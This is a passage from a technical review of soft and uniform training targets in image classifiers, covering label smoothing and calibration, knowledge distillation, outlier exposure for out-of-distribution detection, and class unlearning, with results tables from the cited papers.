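Real networks stop short of the optimum, so smoothed and ordinary networks differ in degree. When Guo, Ross and colleagues trained image classifiers for 800 epochs, representations collapsed faster and further in the smoothed networks than in the ordinary ones.

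### Calibration

The table shows the expected calibration errors that Müller and colleagues measured.

| Task | Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels, temperature scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing calibrated all three models without a separate adjustment, though temperature scaling calibrated each one slightly better. In translation, smoothing also raised the BLEU score, while temperature scaling produced only a small part of that gain, so better calibration explains only some of the benefit. The smoothed translation model also had a worse log-likelihood on the correct next token at every temperature tested.

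Guo, Ross and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both kinds of network. Afterwards, the smoothed networks had higher calibration error on all three datasets, for example 1.89% against 1.41% on CIFAR-10 and 6.52% against 5.56% on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the tight clusters, because a misclassified image tends to land near the centre of the wrong cluster, where the network is confident. This agrees with the loss of refinement described in the previous section.

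### Better teachers, worse students

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output distributions, often at a temperature T above 1, which raises the small probabilities. The student can learn more from these distributions than from the labels because the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes differ from image to image.

Müller and colleagues first noticed with handwritten digits that a more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. A teacher trained with ordinary labels and dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The teachers differed in both smoothing and dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

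A second, cleaner experiment used CIFAR-10. A 56-layer ResNet taught AlexNet, an older and weaker design, which learned only from the teacher's outputs. Müller and colleagues varied the softness of those outputs either by raising the temperature of a teacher trained with ordinary labels or by training teachers with more label smoothing. To compare the two methods, they converted the probability that each teacher gave to wrong classes into an equivalent ε.

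Every student of the ordinary teacher beat the students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better than this baseline, and sometimes did worse, although smoothing had made their teachers more accurate. The geometry predicts this result, because a teacher that fits its smoothed targets perfectly gives the same output for every image of a class. Training a student to copy that teacher is then equivalent to training it directly on smoothed labels.

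Müller and colleagues also estimated the lost information directly by measuring the mutual information between an image's identity and the difference between its airplane and dog logits. They used 300 training images of each class, with random crops and flips as the source of noise. If each image had a clearly distinct value, the result would be log 600 ≈ 6.4 nats. If the images collapsed to one value per class, it would be log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which is no more than the label provides. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, and late in training it was only slightly above log 2.

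The estimate measures differences between images relative to the noise, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. This means a lower temperature can't restore the lost information, though it did restore the answers of the nearly flat model described at the start. But the estimate covers only one logit difference, so the information may still exist elsewhere in the network.

### Are smoothing and distillation incompatible?

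In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) accept that smoothing erases information but argue that it helps student networks overall. In their view, information about how much a poodle resembles a tench is of little use to a student, since the two are easy to tell apart. They argue that smoothing helps with the harder task of distinguishing toy from miniature poodles, because it moves the centres of those two clusters further apart.

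In the ImageNet experiments, which used T = 1, the smoothed and ordinary teachers were about equally accurate. Replacing the ordinary teacher with the smoothed one raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% and a ResNet-50 student's from 76.3% to 77.1%. Gains were larger on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, but they are harder to interpret because the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate there.

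Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, propose that the answer depends on temperature. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their student networks, first with an ordinary teacher, then with a smoothed one. MobileNetV2 is a compact network.

| Data and student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
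| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 |

The smoothed teacher is better in every row at T = 1. At T = 3, the smaller students score two to three points lower with the smoothed teacher than with an ordinary one, but the ResNet-50 students do no worse. The size of the student therefore seems to matter as well as the temperature. When each teacher is used at its best temperature, the smoothed one ranges from about 0.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the choice of teacher makes little difference in practice.

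Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the temperature effect to information that smoothing does not erase. Their smoothed teacher still gave standard poodles a higher probability of being miniature or toy poodles than of being any other incorrect class. They argue that a higher temperature magnifies these probabilities and draws the student's clusters for similar classes back together. They measured this shift for most of the classes they examined, but the relative distances shrank by less than 5%. That seems too small to explain a five-point drop in accuracy, so the evidence for the temperature effect is stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it.

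They also suggest that Müller and colleagues found harm because they distilled at higher temperatures. This fits the digit experiment, where the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to a high temperature, but not the CIFAR-10 experiment, which used T = 1 for all the smoothed teachers. The remaining disagreement may arise because the CIFAR-10 teacher fitted its training images almost perfectly, leaving almost nothing in its outputs beyond the label. ImageNet networks fit their training images less closely, so they keep more of the resemblances.

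### Softness without resemblance

Two papers separate the softness of a teacher's outputs from their content. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's outputs with a uniform distribution. The students trained this way were at least as accurate as distilled ones, but their predictions did not become more like the teacher's, particularly where the teacher was wrong. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares label smoothing with distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two methods gave similar gains on the full training sets, but only distillation made efficient use of smaller ones. Accuracy after training on plenty of data is thus a poor measure of how much a student learns from its teacher, which may be why the earlier dispute involved such small differences.

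In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) deliberately remove information to stop competitors from copying a model through its outputs. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to the average KL divergence between each image's output and the mean output for its class. The penalty is zero when all images of a class receive the same output. A copier could rescale the outputs to magnify small differences, so training penalises the worst case for each class over a range of temperatures.

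With every distillation method that Ye and colleagues tested, students copied from these models were less accurate than students trained with plain label smoothing. Yet the protected models themselves were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones. Their outputs cluster near the ordinary label instead of a softened one. Making outputs the same for every image of a class is therefore enough to withhold information from a student, even if the outputs aren't soft.

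### What stays in the network

Distillation tests only the information that reaches the output. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested the penultimate layer directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers to their penultimate-layer activations for other tasks. They also measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average within-class distance to the average overall distance.

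Label smoothing raised separation from 0.349 to 0.420 and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%, but it made the frozen activations less useful for most other tasks. Accuracy at identifying car models, which ImageNet's labels don't distinguish, fell from 60.3% to 54.8%, and accuracy at identifying types of food fell from 74.6% to 72.7%. Accuracy on cat and dog breeds, most of which are ImageNet classes, rose from 92.0% to 92.9%. Across the losses, greater separation was associated with worse transfer.

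*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain in accuracy doesn't require this loss. Smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the correct logit minus the average logit. When the network's top answer is wrong, this penalty still pushes the correct logit down, which is related to the uneven effect that Xia and colleagues found. MaxSup instead penalises the highest logit, whether or not it is the correct one. A ResNet-50 trained with MaxSup reached 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.9% with smoothing and 76.4% with ordinary training.

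Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on frozen activations. It scored 81.4% when the network had ordinary training, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. Kornblith and colleagues measured a much smaller loss from smoothing on the same task and architecture, from 92.4% to 91.6%, and their baseline was 11 points higher. The size of the loss evidently depends a good deal on how the network and the classifier are trained.

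Kornblith and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a new one fitted to 40,000 labelled ImageNet images. Activations from ordinary training gave the worst results, and those with greater class separation did better. Smoothing therefore makes the right class easier to read from the penultimate layer. It weakens the information about how an image resembles other classes and how it differs from other images in its own class.

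This loss of information is mostly confined to the end of the network. The hidden states of networks trained with different loss functions were very similar until roughly the last third of the layers. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the new tasks, average accuracy was 86.3% after smoothing and 86.2% after ordinary training. Fine-tuning could have retaught the networks the missing distinctions, but the similarity of the earlier layers suggests that they had kept much of the information. The smoothed networks were trained with smoothing from the start, so the experiments don't show that a soft target would have the same effect on a network that had already learned its task.

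## Outlier exposure: uniform outputs for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier of handwritten digits will assign a digit even to a photograph of a dog. Outlier exposure trains it to give every digit the same probability in such cases. The whole target is uniform, unlike in label smoothing, because these inputs have no correct label. A uniform output can therefore accurately reflect the network's uncertainty, since there is no learned answer to suppress.

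### Confidence without a matching class

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the model can't assign any probability to "none of these". The softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits, although low logits for every class might be a sign that none fits. The top class gets 94% whether its logit is 5 and the nine others are 0, or its logit is −5 and the others are −10. Ordinary training widens the gaps between logits on inputs that belong to a known class, and nothing in the loss keeps those gaps small on other inputs.

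*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites digit classifiers that are 91% confident about random noise. Confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the standard baseline detector flags an input as unfamiliar if its highest probability falls below a threshold. The confidence scores for the two groups often overlap too much for this to work well. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) tested a digit classifier on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With a threshold strict enough to let only 1% of those characters pass as digits, the classifier accepted and correctly labelled just 8% of the real digits.

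### From generated outliers to real ones

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = E_known[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_outliers[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled data. The second, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on auxiliary outliers x′. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the second term is 4.15, compared with a minimum of log 10 ≈ 2.30. The second term is the uniform loss whose gradient stays strong when the network is confident.

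Lee and colleagues had already used this loss in the form KL(u‖p), which differs from it only by a constant. They were mainly concerned with where to get the outliers, since the possible unfamiliar inputs are almost unlimited. In a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, training with 100 outliers scattered over the whole area left the network overconfident near the known data. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller box around the known data, the network became unconfident everywhere outside the two classes.

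To get such nearby outliers for images, Lee and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). An ordinary GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They also rewarded the generator for images on which the classifier's output was close to uniform. The classifier's output is far from uniform on images typical of a known class, and the discriminator easily detects images far from the known data, so the generator does best by making images near the edge of the known data. They alternated between training the classifier and training the GAN.

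With a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, this raised the share of scene photographs detected as outliers from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of SVHN house-number digits. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the settings were tuned on 1,000 images from each set of test outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) also reports that, in a toy problem, the generated samples did not cover the whole boundary of the known data even after much tuning.

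Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the generator with large collections of real data. For SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, which was scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, without the standard 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned trained classifiers for five or ten epochs with λ = 0.5, then tested them on outlier datasets not used in training or tuning.

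In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of known images flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates known images from outliers, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Both are percentages, averaged over the test outliers.

| Known data | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 → 0.1 | 98.0 → 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 → 9.5 | 89.3 → 97.8 |
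| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 → 38.5 | 73.1 → 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 → 14.0 | 64.9 → 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 → 28.2 | 66.5 → 90.6 |

The method also worked for text classifiers trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and λ = 1. With 90% of unfamiliar inputs detected, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions.

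Fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26% and also improved detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the GAN method with its default settings, the CIFAR-10 false alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers brought the rate down to 11.8%.

### Density models and language models

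Some models assign a probability to the whole input instead of choosing a class, and one would expect them to give unfamiliar inputs low probabilities. PixelCNN++, an image model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, did the opposite with house numbers and found them more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC on that test was 15.8%, much worse than guessing. A uniform target over classes makes no sense for such a model, so they used a ranking loss:

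max{0, number of pixels + nll(x_known) − nll(x_outlier)}

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable images. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the known image's by at least one unit per pixel. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 75.8%, and the average over all test outliers rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

For language models trained on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, the target at every position of the Wikipedia outliers was a uniform distribution over all tokens. The AUROC for detecting emails, reviews and other web text rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for a word-level model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for a character-level one.

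These results are good for detection, but a uniform distribution over the vocabulary represents ignorance as poorly here as it does for a missing fact. A model trained on newspaper English can predict much of Wikipedia English, including its grammar and common words, and training toward a uniform target suppresses those predictions. An image classifier has no comparable knowledge of random noise to suppress.

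### Calibration when some inputs have no class

The calibration results in the earlier sections used only test inputs from known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed images from known classes with outliers, aiming for equal numbers, and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong. They measured the root-mean-square (RMS) gap between confidence and accuracy, which penalises large gaps more than the expected calibration error does. With temperature scaling alone, the RMS error was 19.4% for CIFAR-10 and 14.7% for CIFAR-100. Adding outlier exposure reduced these to 9.3% and 8.2%.

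A uniform output on an outlier is still overconfident by this measure, because with ten classes its confidence is 10% and none of the classes is correct. If half the inputs are outliers, this alone gives an RMS error of about 7%. SVHN also has ten classes but had an error of 4.8%, so its test set presumably contained a smaller share of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues corrected for this overconfidence by rescaling each confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which maps a uniform output to zero. The CIFAR-10 error fell further to 6.7%, while the CIFAR-100 error, where 1/K is only 1%, barely changed.

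A uniform output correctly indicates that the network has no basis for favoring any class. Read literally as probabilities, though, it wrongly gives a photograph of a dog a 10% chance of being the digit seven. An extra "reject" class would let the network classify the photograph as none of the digits, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class detected outliers less well, even after outlier exposure.

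### Shrinking the feature vector

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the entropic open-set loss, which uses the same uniform target, in the same year. They also looked at the feature vector F, the hidden state just before the logits. If the last layer has no bias terms, F = 0 makes every logit zero and the output uniform. Ordinary networks already tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and training with the uniform target strengthens this tendency.

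But the uniform target doesn't require a short vector. As in the earlier example of an answer stored where the softmax cancels it, F can be long and still produce equal logits if it points in a suitable direction. Ten logits have only nine independent differences, so in a layer with 1,024 dimensions at least 1,015 directions have no effect on the output. Dhamija and colleagues worried that a small disturbance could push such a vector back to a confident output. Their second loss, which they call Objectosphere, therefore constrains the length directly. It adds to the entropic loss, with some weight,

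- max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for known inputs, which penalises vectors shorter than ξ
- ‖F‖² for unknown inputs, which penalises any length above zero

For unknown inputs, the only minimum is now at F = 0. At test time, one can also multiply each probability by ‖F‖ to get a "scaled" score that uses information the softmax discards.

In a small digit classifier with a two-dimensional feature layer, the entropic loss alone cut the average length of F for Devanagari characters from 32 to 1.5. The Objectosphere loss gave 2.2, so its explicit penalty did not shorten the vectors further. This is unsurprising, because in two dimensions a long vector normally can't produce equal logits in any direction. The Objectosphere loss did lengthen the vectors of known digits, from an average of 50 to 77.

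The larger network, a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, is a better test. Dhamija and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, using half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as unknowns. The table shows the percentage of known images that the network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknowns.

| Method | Other half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.4 | 46.0 |
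| Extra background class | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Entropic open-set | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Objectosphere | 36.0 | 50.7 |
| Objectosphere, scaled | 43.3 | 54.5 |

The uniform target alone performed worse on house numbers than ordinary training, which included no unknowns. Most of the improvement came from using the length of the feature vector. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) reports that the Objectosphere loss gave 89% fewer inconclusive results than the entropic loss in an amino acid classifier.

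### The gap between training outliers and new ones

Outlier exposure is useful only if a network trained toward uniform outputs on one collection of outliers also becomes unsure about others, and the evidence for this is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. It then detected practically every outlier from three datasets it had never seen. When they swapped the two datasets, the CIFAR-10 classifier detected 99.8% of new SVHN images but only 9.9% of images from Tiny ImageNet, which it had not seen in training. The same network without outlier training detected 13.6% of the Tiny ImageNet images.

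Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in digit classifiers. Training with letters as unknowns protected against CIFAR photographs, but training with photographs did not protect against letters. Training with outliers that resemble the known data seems to produce a boundary that also excludes more distant outliers, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results on a toy problem.

Many of the test outliers that Hendrycks and colleagues use are noise, textures or coloured blobs, but their reported averages also include outliers that resemble the training data, for which exposure made little difference. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images, whose classes are different but similar, the false alarm rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the Places365 classifier, tested on 69 scene categories absent from its training data, the rate was 87.3% before exposure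 and 87.5% after.

One likely reason is that the network learns to recognise the source of an image instead of its unfamiliar content. Image collections differ in cropping, sharpness and typical subjects, and the network can use these differences to lower its training loss. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the shift between datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar in text, where detection was weaker unless they first made the outliers look more like the known data.

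More varied outliers help, up to a point. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached a precision-recall score of 78.5% with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with outliers from 30, but additional classes barely improved it. The number of images matters less, since 50,000 worked nearly as well as a much larger sample. Varied outliers aren't always available, though. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults from the sound of industrial machines, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful and recordings of defects are rare.

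Several methods try to fill the gap with artificial outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding noise to known images failed because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOE, which alters real outliers indirectly by changing the network's weights. This works because multiplying a layer's weights by a matrix has the same effect as applying that matrix to the layer's inputs. DOE searches for the small weight change that makes the network perform worst on the outliers, then trains the network to give uniform outputs on them under that change. The paper reports that DOE lowered the average error rate by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with outlier exposure.

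In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) synthesise outliers instead of using real ones. They start at the midpoint between two class clusters in the network's feature space and take random steps biased towards points far from both clusters, rejecting any point that lands too deep inside a class. This produces a wider range of outliers than adding random noise near the boundary. The method clearly beat other ways of synthesising outliers, but that comparison doesn't show whether synthetic outliers are as good as real ones.

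### Ordinary mistakes become harder to spot

Low confidence can mean that an image belongs to no known class, or that it belongs to one but the network is unsure which. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low confidence in the first case, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that this makes confidence less reliable for detecting mistakes on known classes. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without 300,000 random images as outliers. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions and measured the share of mistakes that also passed. Outlier exposure raised this share in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 30.2% to 38.8%.

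The cause seems to lie in how the network represents known images. Outlier exposure packed each class more tightly, lowering the ratio of distances within a class to distances between classes. Tight clusters are easier to separate from distant outliers, but they make misclassified images harder to tell from correctly classified ones. Label smoothing has the same effects on known images, but it applies soft targets to them, which the outlier term never does.

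OpenMix assigns outliers to an extra reject class instead of a uniform target, and it blends each outlier with an image from a known class. A blend of 70% truck and 30% outlier gets the label 0.7 truck and 0.3 reject. At test time, the confidence comes only from the original classes.

Tests of OpenMix's separate parts suggest that the uniform target is one source of the harm. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, 43.3% of mistakes passed the threshold after ordinary training, and 39.6% with OpenMix. When Zhu and colleagues kept the blending but replaced the reject class with a uniform target, the figure rose to 61.8%.

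OpenMix is, however, worse than outlier exposure at rejecting outliers. With the same network and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, 39.7% of outliers passed after OpenMix and 5.3% after outlier exposure, compared with 51.7% after ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a unified method for both problems, but a system that mostly needs to catch unfamiliar inputs would do much better with outlier exposure.

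### Results from 2026

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question whether a uniform target is right even for outliers. A school bus belongs to none of the classes "cat", "dog" and "truck", but it resembles a truck. A uniform target removes information about that resemblance, much as label smoothing does for known images. Their method replaces the uniform target with the network's own output at a raised temperature, so "truck" still ranks first. A loss term adjusts the temperature during training so that the targets become nearly uniform.

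They tested this with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates near outliers, which resemble the known classes, from far ones. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known images. The false alarm rate used by Hendrycks and colleagues swaps the roles of outliers and known images, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

| Known data and outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
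|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

AOE improves on the uniform target in every row, though often by little. The benefit of outlier exposure depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 it helped far more with near outliers than with far ones, although near outliers are supposed to be harder to detect. In that case, the training outliers and one of the two near test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, so the network may have learned to recognise that dataset.

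The benefit almost disappeared on ImageNet-200, where the known images and the training outliers both came from ImageNet, leaving fewer differences in source for the model to exploit. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and uses no training outliers, accepted only 25.3% of the far outliers on ImageNet-200. DOE did worse than plain outlier exposure in five of the six rows, which casts doubt on how well its earlier gains carry over to other tests.

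*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses outliers without a uniform target. Its method, RecOE, fits one low-dimensional subspace to the feature vectors of known images and another to those of the outliers, while training the network to keep the two subspaces apart. It scores a new image by how much better the first subspace reconstructs its features than the second does. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, RecOE accepted 36.3% of test outliers, compared with 61.9% for outlier exposure. Mahalanobis++, which also uses features but needs no outliers, accepted 49.5%.

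With 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE accepted fewer test outliers than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was five points lower.

Shen, Fang and colleagues also fitted the two subspaces to an ordinary ImageNet network without changing its weights. This version accepted 46.8% of outliers, compared with 75.2% for the same network's highest output probability. The network's hidden states therefore already contained information about which images were unfamiliar, much of which its confidence didn't reflect.

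## Unlearning a class in image classifiers

Outlier exposure flattens a classifier's output on images it never learned to classify, whereas class unlearning aims to remove its ability to recognize a class it has already learned. For example, a person whose face is one of the classes in a recognition system might ask to be removed. Retraining the network without that class would work but takes a lot of computation, so most methods fine-tune the existing network with new targets for the unwanted images.

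### Random labels, an untrained teacher and the nearest wrong class

The simplest new target is a random label. Each time an image from the forget set comes up in training, the method draws a class at random and treats it as correct. If all K classes are equally likely, the target for each class averages 1/K. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average gradient on logit k is p_k − 1/K, the same as for a uniform target, although individual updates are noisier.

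This equivalence can fail in two cases. If the method draws one label per image and keeps it, a large network can memorise the labels and become confident in wrong answers. If the method never draws the true class, the average target is 0 for that class and 1/(K−1) for each of the others. To fit that target, the network still has to recognise the true class well enough to give it a probability near 0.

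Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tested random relabelling as a way to make a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn images. When they relabelled a whole class, the network misclassified 88.1% of that class's images, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. When they relabelled only 100 images from one class, the network still classified all 100 correctly, presumably because the rest of the class kept its correct label.

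Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replace the random label with the output of an "incompetent teacher", a network with random weights and no training. The student starts as a copy of the original network, which also serves as the competent teacher. For each image x, the loss is

L = (1 − l) · KL(T_competent(x)‖S(x)) + l · KL(T_incompetent(x)‖S(x))

where S is the student's output and l is 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the others. The student thus copies the original network on retained images and the untrained one on forgotten images. The teacher comes first in the divergence, which is the order that pushes hard even when the student is very confident.

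On CIFAR-10, the untrained teacher gives each class a probability of about 10%, so the target is nearly uniform. Chundawat and colleagues also tried a teacher that outputs equal probabilities plus a little Gaussian noise. With this teacher, accuracy on the forgotten class, rocket photographs, fell from 88% to 5%, compared with 1% with the untrained teacher and 4% for a retrained model. The untrained network therefore seems to add little to a plain uniform target. Its outputs still slightly favor some classes, and *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) reduces this bias by averaging several untrained networks and correcting what remains.

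Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, choose a specific wrong class for each image. Their Boundary Shrink method changes the image in the direction that increases the original network's loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

If ε is large enough, x′ crosses into a neighbouring class, and the original network's label for x′ becomes the target for x. Most images cross into a few similar classes, so the targets are not uniform on average. Each target is also a single, definite wrong class. But Chen and colleagues train for only ten epochs at a very low learning rate, aiming to leave the images close to the new boundary, where the network is unsure.

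Their faster variant, Boundary Expanding, adds an extra output class, trains the network to assign the forget set to that class, and then deletes the class. It does not specify how to divide the probability among the remaining classes.

On CIFAR-10, random labels reduced accuracy on the forgotten training images to 10.4%, again about what guessing would give. Boundary Shrink reduced it to 5.9% and Boundary Expanding to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues argue that random labels also shift the boundaries between the other classes at random, but the damage was modest. Accuracy on test images from the remaining classes was 81.8% with random labels and 83.1% with Boundary Shrink, compared with 85.7% for a retrained model.

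### Why the retrained model became the standard

Low accuracy on the forget set is a poor goal by itself, because a model trained without those images may still classify many of them correctly. Golatkar and colleagues therefore define forgetting to mean that any test of the unlearned network's weights gives results with the same distribution as the same test on a network trained without the forget set.

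A CIFAR-10 network retrained without 100 images of one class misclassified only 19.3% of those images, not much more than its 14.6% error on ordinary test images. It had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the class. Chundawat and colleagues found a more extreme case in a network that recognises activities such as walking from smartphone sensors. Retrained without one person's data, it still classified 99.1% of that person's recordings correctly. Accuracy on those recordings was 94.2% after unlearning with the incompetent teacher and 53.0% after unlearning with random labels, so random labels lowered accuracy far more than forgetting required.

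If the forget set is a whole class, a model retrained without it can't classify that class's images correctly, but its outputs on them are still far from uniform. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles. It classified most automobiles as trucks, the most similar remaining class.

A uniform target also gives the forgotten class a probability of 1/K. If a model is retrained without that class but keeps an output for it, every training image pushes that logit down, so the class's probability should end up near zero. Chundawat and colleagues report that their method left 4.2% and 9.9% accuracy on two forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, where the retrained model had 0%. They argue that the remaining accuracy improves privacy, but its difference from the retrained model's accuracy is a sign that the network was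 once trained on the class.

### Flat outputs can reveal a deletion

Golatkar and colleagues call this kind of giveaway the Streisand effect, because an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They plotted the entropy of a network's outputs on retained, forgotten and test images. The retrained model was less confident about forgotten images than about its training images, but its outputs were not uniform. After training with random labels, the entropies of the forgotten images clustered around the value for pure guessing. Someone with a collection of images could look for that cluster and learn which ones the model's owner had tried to remove.

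The entropy histograms of Chen and colleagues show the same problem for a whole class. The original network had low entropy on both the retained and the forgotten training images. In the model retrained without the class, entropy on the forgotten images was clearly higher, and the two boundary methods produced similar distributions. Random labels raised entropy much further. A network is therefore more uncertain about a class it has never seen, but a uniform target makes it too uncertain.

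This also changes how to interpret membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. Chen and colleagues want the attack to succeed as often on the unlearned model as on the retrained one, and treat a rate near zero as a sign of the Streisand effect. Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower rate as better. For photographs of babies, the attack gave a membership probability of 0.91 with their retrained vision transformer and 0.14 with their unlearned one, a gap that could identify the forgotten images.

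They also propose a score that doesn't require a retrained model. It is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the unlearned model's outputs and those of the untrained teacher. They warn that the ideal score is whatever a retrained model would get, not 1. Their method overshoots this target in all ten of their main comparisons. On rocket photographs, for example, a ResNet-18 scored 0.87 before unlearning and 0.99 afterwards, while the retrained model scored 0.93.

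Unlearning a class this way can leave a model underconfident, as the baby photographs show. The task was to sort images into 20 broad categories, and the correct one here was "people". The retrained ResNet-18 got 82% right and the unlearned one 77%, so, as in the earlier example, a model with flat outputs still usually ranked the correct answer first. But the unlearned model's score of 0.98 means that its outputs were almost as flat as the untrained teacher's, so its confidence must have been far below 77%.

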